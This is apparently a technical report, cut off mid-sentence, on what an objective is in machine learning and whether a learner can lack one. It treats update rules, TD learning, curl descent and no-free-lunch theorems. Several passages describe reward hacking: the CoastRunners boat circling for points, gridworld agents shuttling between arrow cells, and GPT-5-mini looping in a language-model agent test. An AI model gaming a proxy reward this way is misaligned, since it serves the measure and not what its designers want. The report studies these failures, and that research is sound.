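# Whether any learning system can truly lack an objective

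## What counts as an objective, and what could "none" mean?

In machine learning, an objective is a quantity that training pushes a system to improve, or that the system's behaviour in fact tends to improve. Designers usually write one down, such as an error rate to lower or a score to raise. When the written quantity differs from what the designer wants, researchers call the objective misspecified, and some hold that a misspecified objective can be worse than none. Learning systems with bad objectives are familiar, but it is less clear what having none would mean, because quite different systems might qualify: one that acts at random, one that does nothing, or one that learns from meaningless rewards.

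The standard example of a bad objective comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that learned to play it. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress round the course, although most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, ahead of the other boats. The agent learned to steer into an isolated lagoon, turn in a wide circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 per cent more than human players, despite catching fire, ramming other boats and going the wrong way up the track.

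If finishing is what counts, the agent did worse than a competent player. But a boat that idled at the start line would not have finished either, and neither, probably, would one whose controls moved at random. Clark and Amodei were warning about easily measured stand-ins for what people want, so they didn't need to choose among these comparisons. The claim that the points were worse than no objective depends on which one is used.

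The points rule was only part of the problem. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been laid out differently or there had been no lagoon. Whether a written objective works as intended can therefore depend on the course.

### Rewards, returns and proxies

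*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) recreates the boat race on a small grid, where the boat moves up, down, left or right around a track of eight cells. Four of the cells have arrows that point clockwise. The boat loses 1 point with each step and gains 3 when it enters an arrow cell in the arrow's direction. These points are the *reward*. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, such as "always go clockwise" or "pick any of the four moves with equal probability".

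To compare policies one needs a single number for each. The usual choice is the *expected return*, the total reward that a policy collects on average. In a slightly simplified form of the notation that Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use, it is

$$J(\pi, R) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where π is the policy, R the reward function, and s and a the situation and the action at step t. The symbol E stands for an average over everything that chance decides along the way. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: the textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps and, with γ at 0.99, adds only 0.86.

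With γ set to 1, the boat's return is the plain sum of its rewards. A clockwise lap takes eight steps and crosses four arrows, so it earns 12 − 8 = 4 points, or half a point per step. If the boat instead steps repeatedly onto an arrow cell and back off, each pair of moves earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, also half a point per step. Over an episode of 100 steps both policies return 50, so the reward does not favour the lap.

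Leike and colleagues also kept a score that the agent never saw, equal to clockwise movement minus counter-clockwise movement. On that score, the lapping boat makes a hundred moves of progress and the shuttling boat makes none. The hidden score serves as the *true reward*, a numerical measure of what the designer wants. The visible score is a *proxy reward*, which training uses in its place. Writing the return as J(π, R) lets us evaluate the same policy under each reward. Leike and colleagues trained two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms on the visible reward, and both learned to shuttle. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) describes the same tendency for an agent with only the proxy to learn from to discover the exploit by itself.

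Such failures are called reward hacking. Formal definitions need a threshold for how poor a result must be to count, and Laidlaw and colleagues, for instance, set it at the true reward earned by a chosen starting policy.

Some learners get no rewards. Developers of language models begin with *pretraining*, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as feeding a model massive amounts of diverse data to give it a broad base of information. This produces a base model, or pretrained model, which later training adapts to particular uses. During pretraining, the model learns to predict some parts of its data from other parts, typically the next word of a text from the words before it. The right answers are already in the data, so nobody has to label or grade anything. This is called *self-supervised learning*. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) treat next-word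 prediction as another powerful but imperfect proxy, in this case for giving a sensible response to any prompt.

### Four things the word can mean

When people discuss whether a system "has an objective," they may mean any of four things. These often occur together, which is why people use one word for all of them, but each can occur without some of the others.

The most familiar is the *training objective*, the loss or reward that the designer writes down and the training procedure uses. Rudner and Toner call this the design specification. They set it apart from the ideal specification, which is what the designer wants, and from the revealed specification, which is what the system turns out to do. A training objective can exist on paper and still have no effect. NetHack is a dungeon game whose ultimate aim, called Ascension, is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a maze and carry it back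 to the surface. A program can easily detect Ascension, so a designer could make it the sole source of reward. But Dharna and colleagues note that the event is too rare to provide any usable learning signal. An agent under that scheme would have a perfectly faithful training objective, and would not get better at it. (Researchers commonly reward the game's running score instead, and in a 2021 competition many high-scoring agents camped on the early levels and killed monsters over and over.)

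What training actually improves depends on the *update rule*, the formula a learner uses to change its parameters (its adjustable numbers) at each step. An update rule can increase a quantity that nobody chose or wrote down. This report calls such a quantity an *implicit objective*. Biological evolution is the clearest case. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes evolution, as a first approximation, as selecting organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly success in passing on genes, including through relatives. This quantity improves without a designer, so there is no training objective in the ordinary sense.

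A preference built into the learner may also count as an objective. Training data and rewards usually leave several answers open, and a learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it settle on one of them. For example, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent playing the game CoinRun earned 10 points for touching a coin and nothing for anything else, and in training the coin always lay at the far end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ran skilfully to the end of the level and missed the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins in mid-level, and the agent typically ignored them.

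During training, "get the coin" and "get to the end" earned exactly the same reward, so the training objective cannot explain why the agent came to clearly prefer the end. The preference must have come from the learner, or from how it and those levels fitted together; the 2021 paper suggests that reaching the end was easier to learn. The preference was not hard to change, since scattering the coins over the last fifth of each level during training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere afterwards.

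The last sense is a *goal that the trained system pursues*. Hubinger and colleagues reserve this for systems that search internally through possible outputs or plans and pick those that score well by a criterion stored inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in, as people designed it to, but it has no goal by this standard because it does not search for anything. A neural network that sorts images generally has no goal in this sense either, although it has a training objective. A route planner that a programmer wrote by hand does have a goal, because it searches for the shortest route, even though it has never been trained.

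This demanding definition makes having a goal a matter of internal structure, so watching a system behave will not settle whether it has one. The shuttling boat is an example. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave the gridworld race to language models that had no training on it. The prompt contained the grid as text, the agent's identity and the available moves, but did not describe the aim or how rewards worked. In one episode, GPT-5-mini fell into the two-cell shuttle after step 36 and stayed there, although it wrote in its reasoning that it had been oscillating. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, given the same prompt, drove proper laps and averaged 48.4 on the hidden score, compared with 12.7 for GPT-5-mini.

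GPT-5-mini's loop looks the same from outside as that of the 2017 agents, but those agents had learned from that same reward, whereas GPT-5-mini's habits came from different training. Its loop might come from a goal of collecting points, a habit that serves no goal, or confusion about the grid. The lack of a stated aim does not fully explain the poor scores. When Çağatan and Zhao told a sibling model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its average score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, which was still less than half the Thinking version's average without that instruction.

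### Scoring systems and scoring outcomes

The training objective and the learned goal are different kinds of thing. Hubinger and colleagues define the training objective (their term is "base objective") as the criterion for choosing between possible *systems*, and the learned goal ("mesa-objective") as the criterion one such system uses to choose between possible *outputs*. The expected return above has the first form because it assigns a number to a whole policy, whereas a goal ranks outcomes, or plans by the outcomes they lead to.

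During training, the system acts, the procedure scores what it did, and the update rule uses the score to change the parameters. Once training stops, what the system does usually depends on its parameters and what it observes, and no longer on the training objective. *Reward is not the optimization target* says that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". On that view, reward shaped the network, but that doesn't mean the network rates outcomes by it.

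A reward function also scores situations, so a goal could have exactly the same formula. A goal can also be converted into a score for policies, by averaging the goal's scores over the outcomes that each policy produces. But the score for policies can't be converted back into a single goal, because many goals fit the same training record. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns 1 point for reaching a door, in mazes where every door is red. An agent pursuing either "reach doors" or "reach red things" would get full marks. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the two goals would send the agent to different places. So the claim that a system pursues what its designer trained it on is a claim about the system's internals, and it needs separate evidence.

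Removing one sort of objective therefore does not necessarily remove the other. A system can still have a goal after its designer switches off the reward, and training with a reward can produce a system that has no goal.

### Candidates for "no objective"

A comparison needs a *baseline*, the system or state that stands for "no objective", and the possible baselines do not all remove the same thing. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses two. The first is uninformed behaviour, a policy that carries no information about the environment or what the designer wants, typically an untrained neural network with random parameters. The second is an uninformed target, a reward function that carries no such information but is given to an agent that knows its environment and maximises the reward competently.

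Even "random" and "uninformative" can each mean several things. An untrained network may strongly favour one action in a given situation, whereas the *uniform random policy* gives every available action the same probability. A reward can be uninformative because it is constant, because it is random noise redrawn at every step, or because it is a fixed function chosen at random. A fixed random function still ranks outcomes, though in an arbitrary order.

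Leike and colleagues discuss doing nothing as a baseline for side effects, where a designer measures an agent's impact against what would have happened without it. The result of doing nothing depends on who else is acting. In Marklund and colleagues' example, when a software agent at an electricity company is idle, its human managers keep the grid running. The boat has no "stay" move, so to idle it has to keep steering into a wall.

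Two more candidates are training methods that use no reward for the task. Novelty search favours behaviour unlike what has come before, and curiosity methods reward an agent for situations that it predicts badly or has rarely seen. The last candidate is a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has not yet been tuned to follow instructions or to give responses people prefer.

| Baseline | What it removes | What it leaves |
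|---|---|---|
| Random policy | Training, and (if uniform) any preference among the listed actions | The list of actions, and whatever the environment makes of them |
| Inaction | The system's own influence on events | The course that events take without it |
| Uninformative reward | Information about which behaviour the designer prefers | The update rule and the learner's built-in preferences; with a fixed random function, also an arbitrary ranking of outcomes |
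| Novelty or curiosity | Reward for the task itself | A measure of what counts as new or surprising, and a procedure that seeks more of it |
| Pretrained model | Tuning on instructions, human preferences or rewards | Prediction error as the training objective, and the patterns in the training data |

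## Can every learner be described as pursuing some objective?

Any of these baselines might turn out to have an objective. One argument holds that every system must have one, because any system can be described as maximising something if we have enough freedom in choosing what that something is. If that settled the matter, the phrase "worse than no objective" would be meaningless.

### Fitting an objective to behaviour

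Write down what a system does in every situation. Then define a *utility function*, which gives a number to each possible history h of situations and actions:

$$U(h)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one the system would take}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose U gives 1 to every history a system actually produces and 0 to all others. The system always earns 1, the highest possible score, so it maximises U. Even a rock maximises a function that gives 1 to histories in which it lies still. A boat that laps the course and a boat that steers into a wall each maximise a different function of this kind. If a system acts by chance, U can give 1 to every history it might produce. Under the uniform random policy every history is possible, so U is constant.

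A constant favours nothing. If the reward is c at every step of an episode of fixed length, the return is

$$J(\pi, c) = c\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t$$

and since π does not appear on the right, every policy is optimal. (If the agent could end the episode early, the lengths would differ, and a positive c would favour carrying on.)

A well-known argument uses *coherence* to conclude that a capable AI must pursue goals. An agent that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea will pay a little for each swap, and end up with its original drink and less money. Agents that avoid every loss of this kind behave as though they maximise the average of some utility function, which some people took to mean that a capable AI must have goals. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disagreed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces his reply to two premises: any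 behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. So a system can maximise some utility function without being goal-directed. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* similarly notes that whatever we watch an agent do, it could have a utility function that rates exactly that history above all others.

The second premise needs a definition of "goal-directed", and Shah gave no formal one. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes it as "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely", which seems to rule out the rock. Grace argues against Shah that coherence arguments do imply some pressure toward goal-directed behavior. But that claim is about which systems are likely to come about, so it doesn't make the utility function above any better at distinguishing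 a planner from a rock.

Nobody can write that function down without already knowing everything the system does, so it predicts nothing. Neuroscientists are also tempted to propose such functions when they look for the purpose of changes in the brain. In *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity*, Bredenberg and Savin (2023) consider a theorist who proposes that a neural system's objective is to behave exactly as it does. They call this vacuous because it neither simplifies the data nor predicts anything beyond them. They consider an objective good if it is simple and explains many phenomena.

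The philosopher Daniel Dennett had earlier proposed a similar test in *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981), based on a strategy for prediction he calls the *intentional stance*. You treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world, and predict that it will act accordingly. The alternatives are to predict from physics or from what the thing's design is supposed to make it do. Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance really does have beliefs. Astrology is his example of a strategy that fails. Astrologers can describe any life in terms of the stars, but their predictions come true only by luck or vagueness.

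The test excludes the trivial utility function but still admits many other cases. Dennett applies the strategy to a thermostat, which turns off the boiler once it "believes" the room is warm enough, and even to lightning. An electrician once explained to him how to protect a water pump by saying that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into second-best paths. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* is stricter, and reserves talk of goals for cases where such talk unites behaviour that no single mechanical explanation covers. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers them all. A thermostat does one thing by one mechanism, so saying "it wants the room at 65 degrees" adds little to the mechanical explanation.

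Both tests can be met to varying degrees, and both depend on what other explanations are available. A learner has parameters that change, so we can ask the more exact yes-or-no question of whether any quantity improves as they change.

### Rules that improve a given loss

The simplest case is *gradient descent* on a loss L. The gradient of L, written ∇L, is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. Gradient descent moves each parameter downhill in proportion to its slope, so a learner that follows this rule has L as an objective.

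Many rules don't have this form. Take a learner with two parameters, a and b, whose rates of change are

$$\dot a = -a-b, \qquad \dot b = a-b.$$

From any start, the pair spirals in towards (0, 0). If this rule were the gradient of some function, the effect of b on a's rate of change would equal the effect of a on b's, because both would be the same second derivative of that function, and the order of differentiation doesn't matter. Here the two effects are −1 and +1, so the rule is not the gradient of any function. But half the squared distance from the centre, L = ½(a² + b²), changes at the rate −(a² + b²), which is negative everywhere except at the centre, so the spiral has an implicit objective even though it isn't gradient descent.

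Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, proved that this always works. If a rule lowers a loss, one can write it as *natural* gradient descent on that loss, which means the downhill direction multiplied by a suitable matrix. Let g be the update and y = −∇L the ordinary downhill direction. The rule lowers L exactly when y·g > 0, so that the angle between the two is less than 90 degrees. Now build the matrix

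$$M = \frac{yy^\top}{y^\top g} + \sum_i u_i u_i^\top$$

where the vectors u span all the directions at right angles to g. Multiplying M by g makes every term in the sum vanish and leaves y. So Mg = y, and therefore g = −M⁻¹∇L. M is also positive definite, meaning that it gives every non-zero vector x a positive squared length, xᵀMx. That length could be zero only if x were at right angles both to y and to every u. Being at right angles to every u would make x a multiple of g, and g is not at right angles to y.

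In the spiral at the point (1, 0), for instance, y is (−1, 0) and g is (−1, 1), so we can take u = (1, 1). Then

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Mg=\begin{pmatrix}-1\\0\end{pmatrix}=y.$$

M works as a new way of measuring distance (a *metric*), under which the step that looks sideways is the steepest way down. Shoji and colleagues tried the construction on a linear system much like the spiral, and on a network trained to recognise handwritten digits by feedback alignment, which passes errors back through fixed random connections.

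The theorem also covers learning rules that don't improve steadily. Shoji and colleagues require only that the loss be lower after some fixed period m than at the start of that period. The loss may rise temporarily, because its average over the period still falls steadily and can replace it in the proof. Versions of the theorem hold for small discrete steps and, on average, for random ones.

But the proof starts from a loss, supplied in advance, that the rule reduces. The theorem derives a metric from that loss and cannot show that an arbitrary rule has such a loss. Shoji and colleagues take their result to support the idea that the gradient is fundamental to all learning processes, which is fair if "learning" already means improvement on some measure.

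The theorem's extension to losses that change with time shows how little a match can mean. If the loss is minus the reading on a clock, it falls under any update rule, even one that changes nothing, and the theorem still supplies a metric once time is counted as an extra parameter. The rock's utility function has the same problem. An objective for an update rule therefore has to be a function of the learner's parameters alone, because otherwise every rule would have one.

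### One rule, many objectives

Even with that restriction, a rule that has one objective has many. In the spiral, ½(a² + b²) falls, but so does ½(a² + 2b²), whose rate of change, −a² + ab − 2b², is negative everywhere away from the centre. The two functions rank points differently. For example, (0, 1) has a lower value than (1.2, 0) under the first function but a higher value under the second. Nothing in the rule makes either function the real objective.

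Bredenberg and Savin run into the same difficulty with the brain. For small changes, a learning rule reduces a loss whenever its update and the gradient point in broadly opposite directions, and many losses can meet this condition at once. Knowing where learning ends up doesn't do much to identify the loss, since infinitely many functions share any given minimum. One objective can therefore "masquerade" as another, as they put it. For example, some neuroscientists have proposed that synapses change to keep the excitation and inhibition reaching a cell in balance. According to more recent theories, the balance may be only a by-product of the brain's learning to predict its input.

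If a rule fits several objectives, a claim such as "this system was really optimising X" needs further support, such as simplicity or a prediction about new cases. But fitting several objectives doesn't show that a system has none.

### Temporal-difference learning

Some of the most widely used rules in reinforcement learning fail the gradient check. *Temporal-difference learning*, or TD, estimates how much reward a fixed policy will collect from each situation onwards. After moving from situation s to s′ with reward r, it changes the parameters θ by

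$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,[\,r+\gamma V_\theta(s') - V_\theta(s)\,]\,\nabla V_\theta(s)$$

where V is the current estimate and α is a step size. The bracket compares the old estimate for s with what the last step suggests it should have been. The update moves the estimate for s towards that target and ignores the fact that the target, which contains another estimate, will move as well.

Suppose TD keeps one estimate for each cell in the boat's gridworld, and the boat laps the eight cells clockwise, spending an eighth of its time in each. The average update for cell 1 depends on the estimate for cell 2 with strength γ/8, but the update for cell 2 depends on cell 3 and not on cell 1. The average update is therefore not the gradient of any function, because a gradient would require cells 1 and 2 to affect each other's updates equally. If the boat instead shuttles between two cells, each estimate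 affects the other's average update with strength γ/2, so TD's average update is exact gradient descent.

Ollivier (2018), in *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies*, proved the general result, which holds for neural networks as well as tables. TD descends a weighted measure of the error in V if the policy is *reversible* in its environment, meaning that in the long run the agent moves from s to s′ exactly as often as from s′ to s. A random walk on a network of two-way paths meets this condition, but one-way traffic doesn't. *On the Performance of Temporal Difference Learning With Neural Networks* (2023) remarks that policies in practice are almost never reversible.

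In the other cases, the result depends on how V is built. *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (Liu and Olshevsky, 2020) studies estimates that are sums of fixed features with weights θ. The average update is then B(θ − θ\*), where B is a matrix and θ\* is the point at which the average update is zero. The paper shows that the symmetric part of B gives a true gradient, and it calls the whole update a *gradient splitting*. The rest of B moves θ at right angles to the line joining it to θ\*, so it does not affect progress along that line. As in the spiral, TD's average update shrinks the distance to θ\* even though it is not a gradient.

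So TD with linear features has an implicit objective, but it differs from the usual loss for this problem, the average squared mismatch between V and its target. Lee and He (2019), in *Target-Based Temporal-Difference Learning*, point out that TD does not follow the gradient of the usual loss "or any other objective functions", and that θ\* does not generally minimize that loss. They also interpret each step as descent on a loss whose target is held fixed during the step. The target then moves, so the next step descends a different loss. With neural networks, even the distance can fail to shrink, and TD can diverge.

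### The missing discount factor

*Policy-gradient* methods adjust a policy directly to raise its expected return. The correct gradient of the discounted return weights the contribution from step t by γᵗ, and most programs leave that weight out. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, asked whether the resulting update is the gradient of some other objective. They answered with a task of two states. In the first, one action leads to the second state and the other ends the episode. In the second, one action earns 1 and the other earns nothing. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the better action in each state, with a separate parameter θ controlling each one through the usual S-shaped curve. The shortened update is

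$$F_1=\gamma\,p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2,\qquad F_2=p_1\,p_2(1-p_2).$$

The cross-effects again disagree, by a factor of γ, so for any γ below 1 the update is not the gradient of anything.

The flaw is harmless in this task because both components are positive, so both probabilities rise and the return rises with them. Nota and Thomas point out in a 2026 revision that an update can increase an objective without being its gradient.

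Their other example has a worse outcome. A single parameter sets the probability p of choosing action A in every state, and the discount factor γ is 0, so each choice is credited only with its immediate reward. In the first state, A earns 1 and the alternative earns −1. In the second, A earns −2 and leads to a reward of 100, while the alternative earns 2 and leads to −100. Always choosing A gives the highest return, discounted or undiscounted. But updates from the first state raise the parameter by 2p(1 − p) and updates from the second lower it by 4p(1 − p), so p falls towards zero. The policy approaches the lowest possible discounted return, −1, and the lowest possible undiscounted return, −99.

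This rule has an objective, although it would be natural to say it has none. The objective is the expected sum of the two immediate rewards, ignoring the hundreds. That sum is (2p − 1) + (2 − 4p) = 1 − 2p, and its slope is exactly the update. The learner is competently maximising this sum, even though nobody wrote it down or wants it. In general, any smooth rule with only one parameter is the gradient of some function, because there are no cross-effects between parameters that could be inconsistent.

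Nota and Thomas reviewed eight algorithms from a popular software library. All eight omitted the explicit weight, only one of the eight papers drew attention to the omission, and two contained false claims about gradients. The full algorithms have other components, so the two-state proof doesn't carry over directly to each of them. Practitioners still get good results with such methods, and Nota and Thomas call the reason an open question. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the shortened update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return, which makes that return a possible objective for these methods.

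### A rule that goes round in circles

A learning rule has no objective if no function of the parameters keeps improving under it. A rule that moves the parameters along a path back to their starting point meets this condition, because any function of the parameters has the same value on return as it had at the start.

Ninou, Kadmon and Cayco-Gajic (2025), in *Curl Descent*, describe a very small network with this property. Their interest is in brains, where the same local signals can strengthen one synapse and weaken another. The network multiplies its input by a weight w₁ and then by a weight w₂, and it should learn to multiply by a target s. Its loss is L = ½(s − w₁w₂)². Gradient descent would change each weight in proportion to the other weight times the error s − w₁w₂. Ninou and colleagues reverse the sign for the second weight:

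$$\dot w_1 = w_2(s-w_1w_2),\qquad \dot w_2=-w_1(s-w_1w_2).$$

One weight now descends the loss while the other climbs it. The sum of squares w₁² + w₂² stays constant because its rate of change is 2w₁w₂(s − w₁w₂) − 2w₁w₂(s − w₁w₂) = 0, so the weights can only move around a circle centred on (0, 0).

With s = 1 and starting weights (2, 1), the product is 2, which is too large, and the loss is 0.5. The first weight falls and the second rises, which at first increases the loss. The product peaks at 2.5 when the weights are equal, where the loss is 1.125. The product then falls, and the weights settle near (0.46, 2.19), with a product of 1 and a loss of 0.

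If the weights instead start at (0.5, 0.5), the sum of their squares is 0.5, and on that circle their product can never exceed 0.25. The error therefore never reaches zero, and the weights go round the circle forever, once about every 6.5 units of time, while the loss swings between 0.28 and 0.78. The starting point is one of the points on the circle where the loss is lowest, so the network never does better than it did before training.

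The border between the two outcomes follows from the angle φ of the point (w₁, w₂) on its circle. Writing r² for the sum of squares, we have

$$\dot\varphi = w_1w_2 - s = \tfrac{1}{2}r^2\sin 2\varphi - s.$$

The motion can stop only if the right-hand side can be zero. Since the sine is at most 1, that requires r² ≥ 2s. Ninou and colleagues give the dividing circle as w₁² + w₂² = s, but the calculation gives 2s. With s = 1, for example, a start at (0.9, 0.8) has a sum of squares of 1.45, which is between s and 2s, and the product cannot exceed 0.725.

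On the smaller circles, the rule has no objective. The path returns to its starting point after one full turn, so a function that fell steadily along it would have to be lower at that point than it was at the start, which is impossible. Ninou and colleagues observe that the theorem of Shoji and colleagues doesn't apply here, because no loss of the required kind exists. The theorem does apply from (2, 1), since the loss rises for a time and then drops permanently. Whether the rule has an implicit objective therefore depends on the starting point.

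The result holds for an idealised learner that changes continuously. A computer takes steps of finite size η, and each step multiplies the sum of squares by 1 + η²(s − w₁w₂)², which is slightly more than 1. With η = 0.01, the weights would drift outwards from (0.5, 0.5), cross the border after about 20,000 steps, and then settle on a solution. Strictly, such a program does have a quantity that keeps rising, the size of its weights, but only because finite steps approximate the continuous motion imperfectly. Rescaling the weights to their original size after each step would restore the endless circling.

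### Can such a rule still learn?

Starting from (0.5, 0.5), the two-weight network learns nothing. Larger networks do better. Ninou and colleagues reversed the sign for various fractions of their connections to test how much disorder learning could tolerate, first in linear networks with 220 input and hidden units in total. For connections leading to the output, their theory predicted a limit of half. Beyond that, the original solutions become unstable, but in simulations the networks often still reached a low error. The loss rose sharply, and then the weights settled into another solution.

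Reversing connections from the input was more damaging. If the network had fewer than about three times as many hidden units as inputs, its weights could change chaotically and its performance collapsed.

In some cases the disorder helped. Ninou and colleagues trained a nonlinear network with 1,010 weights and reversed the rule for one of them. With 500 or more training examples, the network learned faster than under gradient descent. Gradient descent can linger near a *saddle*, a nearly flat region from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. The two-weight network suggests that a reversed weight gets past a saddle by briefly raising the loss. Ninou and colleagues caution that the finding still needs testing on more complex, real-world tasks.

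None of these rules is the gradient of any function, but the successful runs still differ from the circling weights. When a run ends with a lower loss, the learner has improved a quantity, and we can usually use the natural-gradient theorem to describe how. For example, Ninou and colleagues list feedback alignment among the methods that, in general, follow no gradient, while Shoji and colleagues computed a metric for it. Both are right, because following an ordinary gradient is a much stricter condition than improving some quantity.

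If learning means lasting improvement on some measure, a rule with no objective cannot learn, because the measure would be its objective. The Hopfield network, a simple model of memory that Bredenberg and Savin mention, fits this definition less well. Its learning rule strengthens connections between units that are active together, so the network can settle into a stored pattern when it starts from part of one. Theorists explain the value of this rule by the stable patterns it creates, without appealing to a loss that it minimises. This leaves open whether some quantity improves anyway.

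## Can a learner have no built-in preference among answers?

If every learner has an inductive bias, like the one that sent the CoinRun agent to the end of the level, then even a learner whose update rule doesn't improve anything step by step still favours some answers over others.

### Four rules that fit the data

*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses bowls of oatmeal as an example. The learner has to predict whether a bowl will be tasty from its temperature, colour and smell, each of which has two possible values. That gives 2³ = 8 kinds of bowl. A rule that labels each kind tasty (T) or not (N) is a *Boolean function* on three bits, and there are 2⁸ = 256 such rules.

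Suppose the learner has tried six of the eight kinds and found none of them tasty. Four rules still fit, because each of the two untried kinds, 110 and 111, could be tasty or not. Two of the four rules label 110 as tasty and two don't, and the same is true of 111. A learner that treats all four rules alike can only guess, and it will be right half the time. Trying a seventh kind won't help, because two rules will still fit and they disagree about the eighth.

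The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made this argument in a 1980 technical report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. A learner that admits every possible rule and prefers none can repeat the labels it has seen but can't label new cases. To do that, it must either be unable to express some rules or rank some above others. Learners that build decision trees, which are branching series of questions, rank the rules. According to the online textbook ArtInt, a tree can represent any Boolean function, but the learner prefers functions with smaller trees. On the oatmeal data it would label everything N, since that takes no questions.

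Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, extended the point to comparisons between learners. Loosely speaking, for any two algorithms A and B, there are "as many" possible truths under which A makes fewer errors on unseen cases as under which B does. This is the *no-free-lunch theorem*. If A answers NN for the untried bowls and B answers TT, each beats the other under one of the four rules, and they tie under the other two. Averaged over the four rules, every learner has an error of one half. Wolpert applies the result to cross-validation, a standard method that tests several learners on held-back data and picks the best. By this count, it does no better than "anti-cross-validation", which picks the worst.

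The tie depends on how we score errors. In a working-paper version, Wolpert notes that some algorithms have an advantage in advance under other measures, such as squared error. For example, if N is coded as 0 and T as 1, a guess of 0 or 1 has an average squared error of one half across the four rules, but a guess of 0.5 always has a squared error of a quarter.

### Is equal weighting neutral?

The theorem's average gives every rule the same weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because under equal weights the bowls already tried carry no information about the others. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) illustrate the assumption in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* with a run of a million 1s, after which 0 and 1 are still equally likely to come next.

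Real data don't look uniformly random. Goldblum and colleagues compressed a large collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, including the program that unpacks it. The chance that uniformly random text of the same length would compress that far is less than 1 in 10 to the power of 1.29 billion.

So the theorem doesn't make all learners equally good in practice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend the weaker claim that any learner that works from data alone will do badly in some situation where another learner does well. They add that many standard methods don't work from data alone, because the user also supplies a set of candidate rules. On their view, the bias comes from that set, not from the general method. But the method can't label an untried bowl without the candidates, so the learner that makes the prediction still has a bias.

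Equal weighting isn't neutral either. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who calls people who adopt it "strongly biased", since they are certain beforehand that the world is irregular. The oatmeal example supports Schurz's point. Of the 256 rules, 70 make exactly four kinds of bowl tasty and only one makes none tasty. A learner that weights the rules equally therefore starts by assigning a 27 per cent probability to an even split and 0.4 per cent to nothing being tasty. With 64 unseen cases, it would be about 97 per cent sure that between 24 and 40 of them were tasty.

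To be neutral about the *number* of tasty kinds, the learner would have to give the single all-N rule as much weight as those 70 rules combined. It can't be neutral about both the rules and the number, so "no preference" has no meaning until we say what the learner is indifferent between.

### What gradient descent prefers

Gradient descent also chooses among answers that fit equally well. Suppose that a learner has two weights and a single fact to fit:

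$$w_1+2w_2=5.$$

Every point on a line satisfies this equation, so the training objective, L = ½(5 − w₁ − 2w₂)², is zero all along the line and can't favour one point over another. The downhill direction is

$$-\nabla L=(5-w_1-2w_2)\,(1,\,2),$$

so every step moves the weights in the proportion 1 to 2. From (0, 0) the learner passes through points of the form (c, 2c) and stops when c + 4c = 5, which is at (1, 2). From (3, 0) it passes through (3 + c, 2c) and stops when 3 + 5c = 5, at (3.4, 0.8).

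In each case, the learner ends at the solution nearest its starting point, because it moves at right angles to the line of solutions. When it starts from zero, the nearest solution is the one with the smallest *norm*, the square root of w₁² + w₂². The norm is 2.24 at (1, 2) and 3.49 at (3.4, 0.8).

Training ends with weights whose norm is small only compared with the other solutions, though the program contains no instruction to keep them small. Smallness can therefore look like an implicit objective, but the norm rises from 0 to 2.24 during training, whereas the spiral rule kept reducing the distance to the centre.

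The preference also depends on how the programmer writes the model. If we replace w₂ by 3v and train w₁ and v instead, the equation becomes w₁ + 6v = 5. Starting from zero, gradient descent now ends at w₁ = 0.14 and v = 0.81, so w₂ = 2.43. The fact to fit and the starting prediction are the same, but the learner reaches a different answer because the "nearest" solution is now the one nearest in w₁ and v, not in w₁ and w₂.

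### Turning a preference into a penalty

There is a standard way to write a preference among answers as part of a loss. A *prior* gives each rule f a probability P(f) before any data arrive. After data D, Bayes' rule multiplies this by the probability of the data under the rule. Taking logarithms and changing the sign gives

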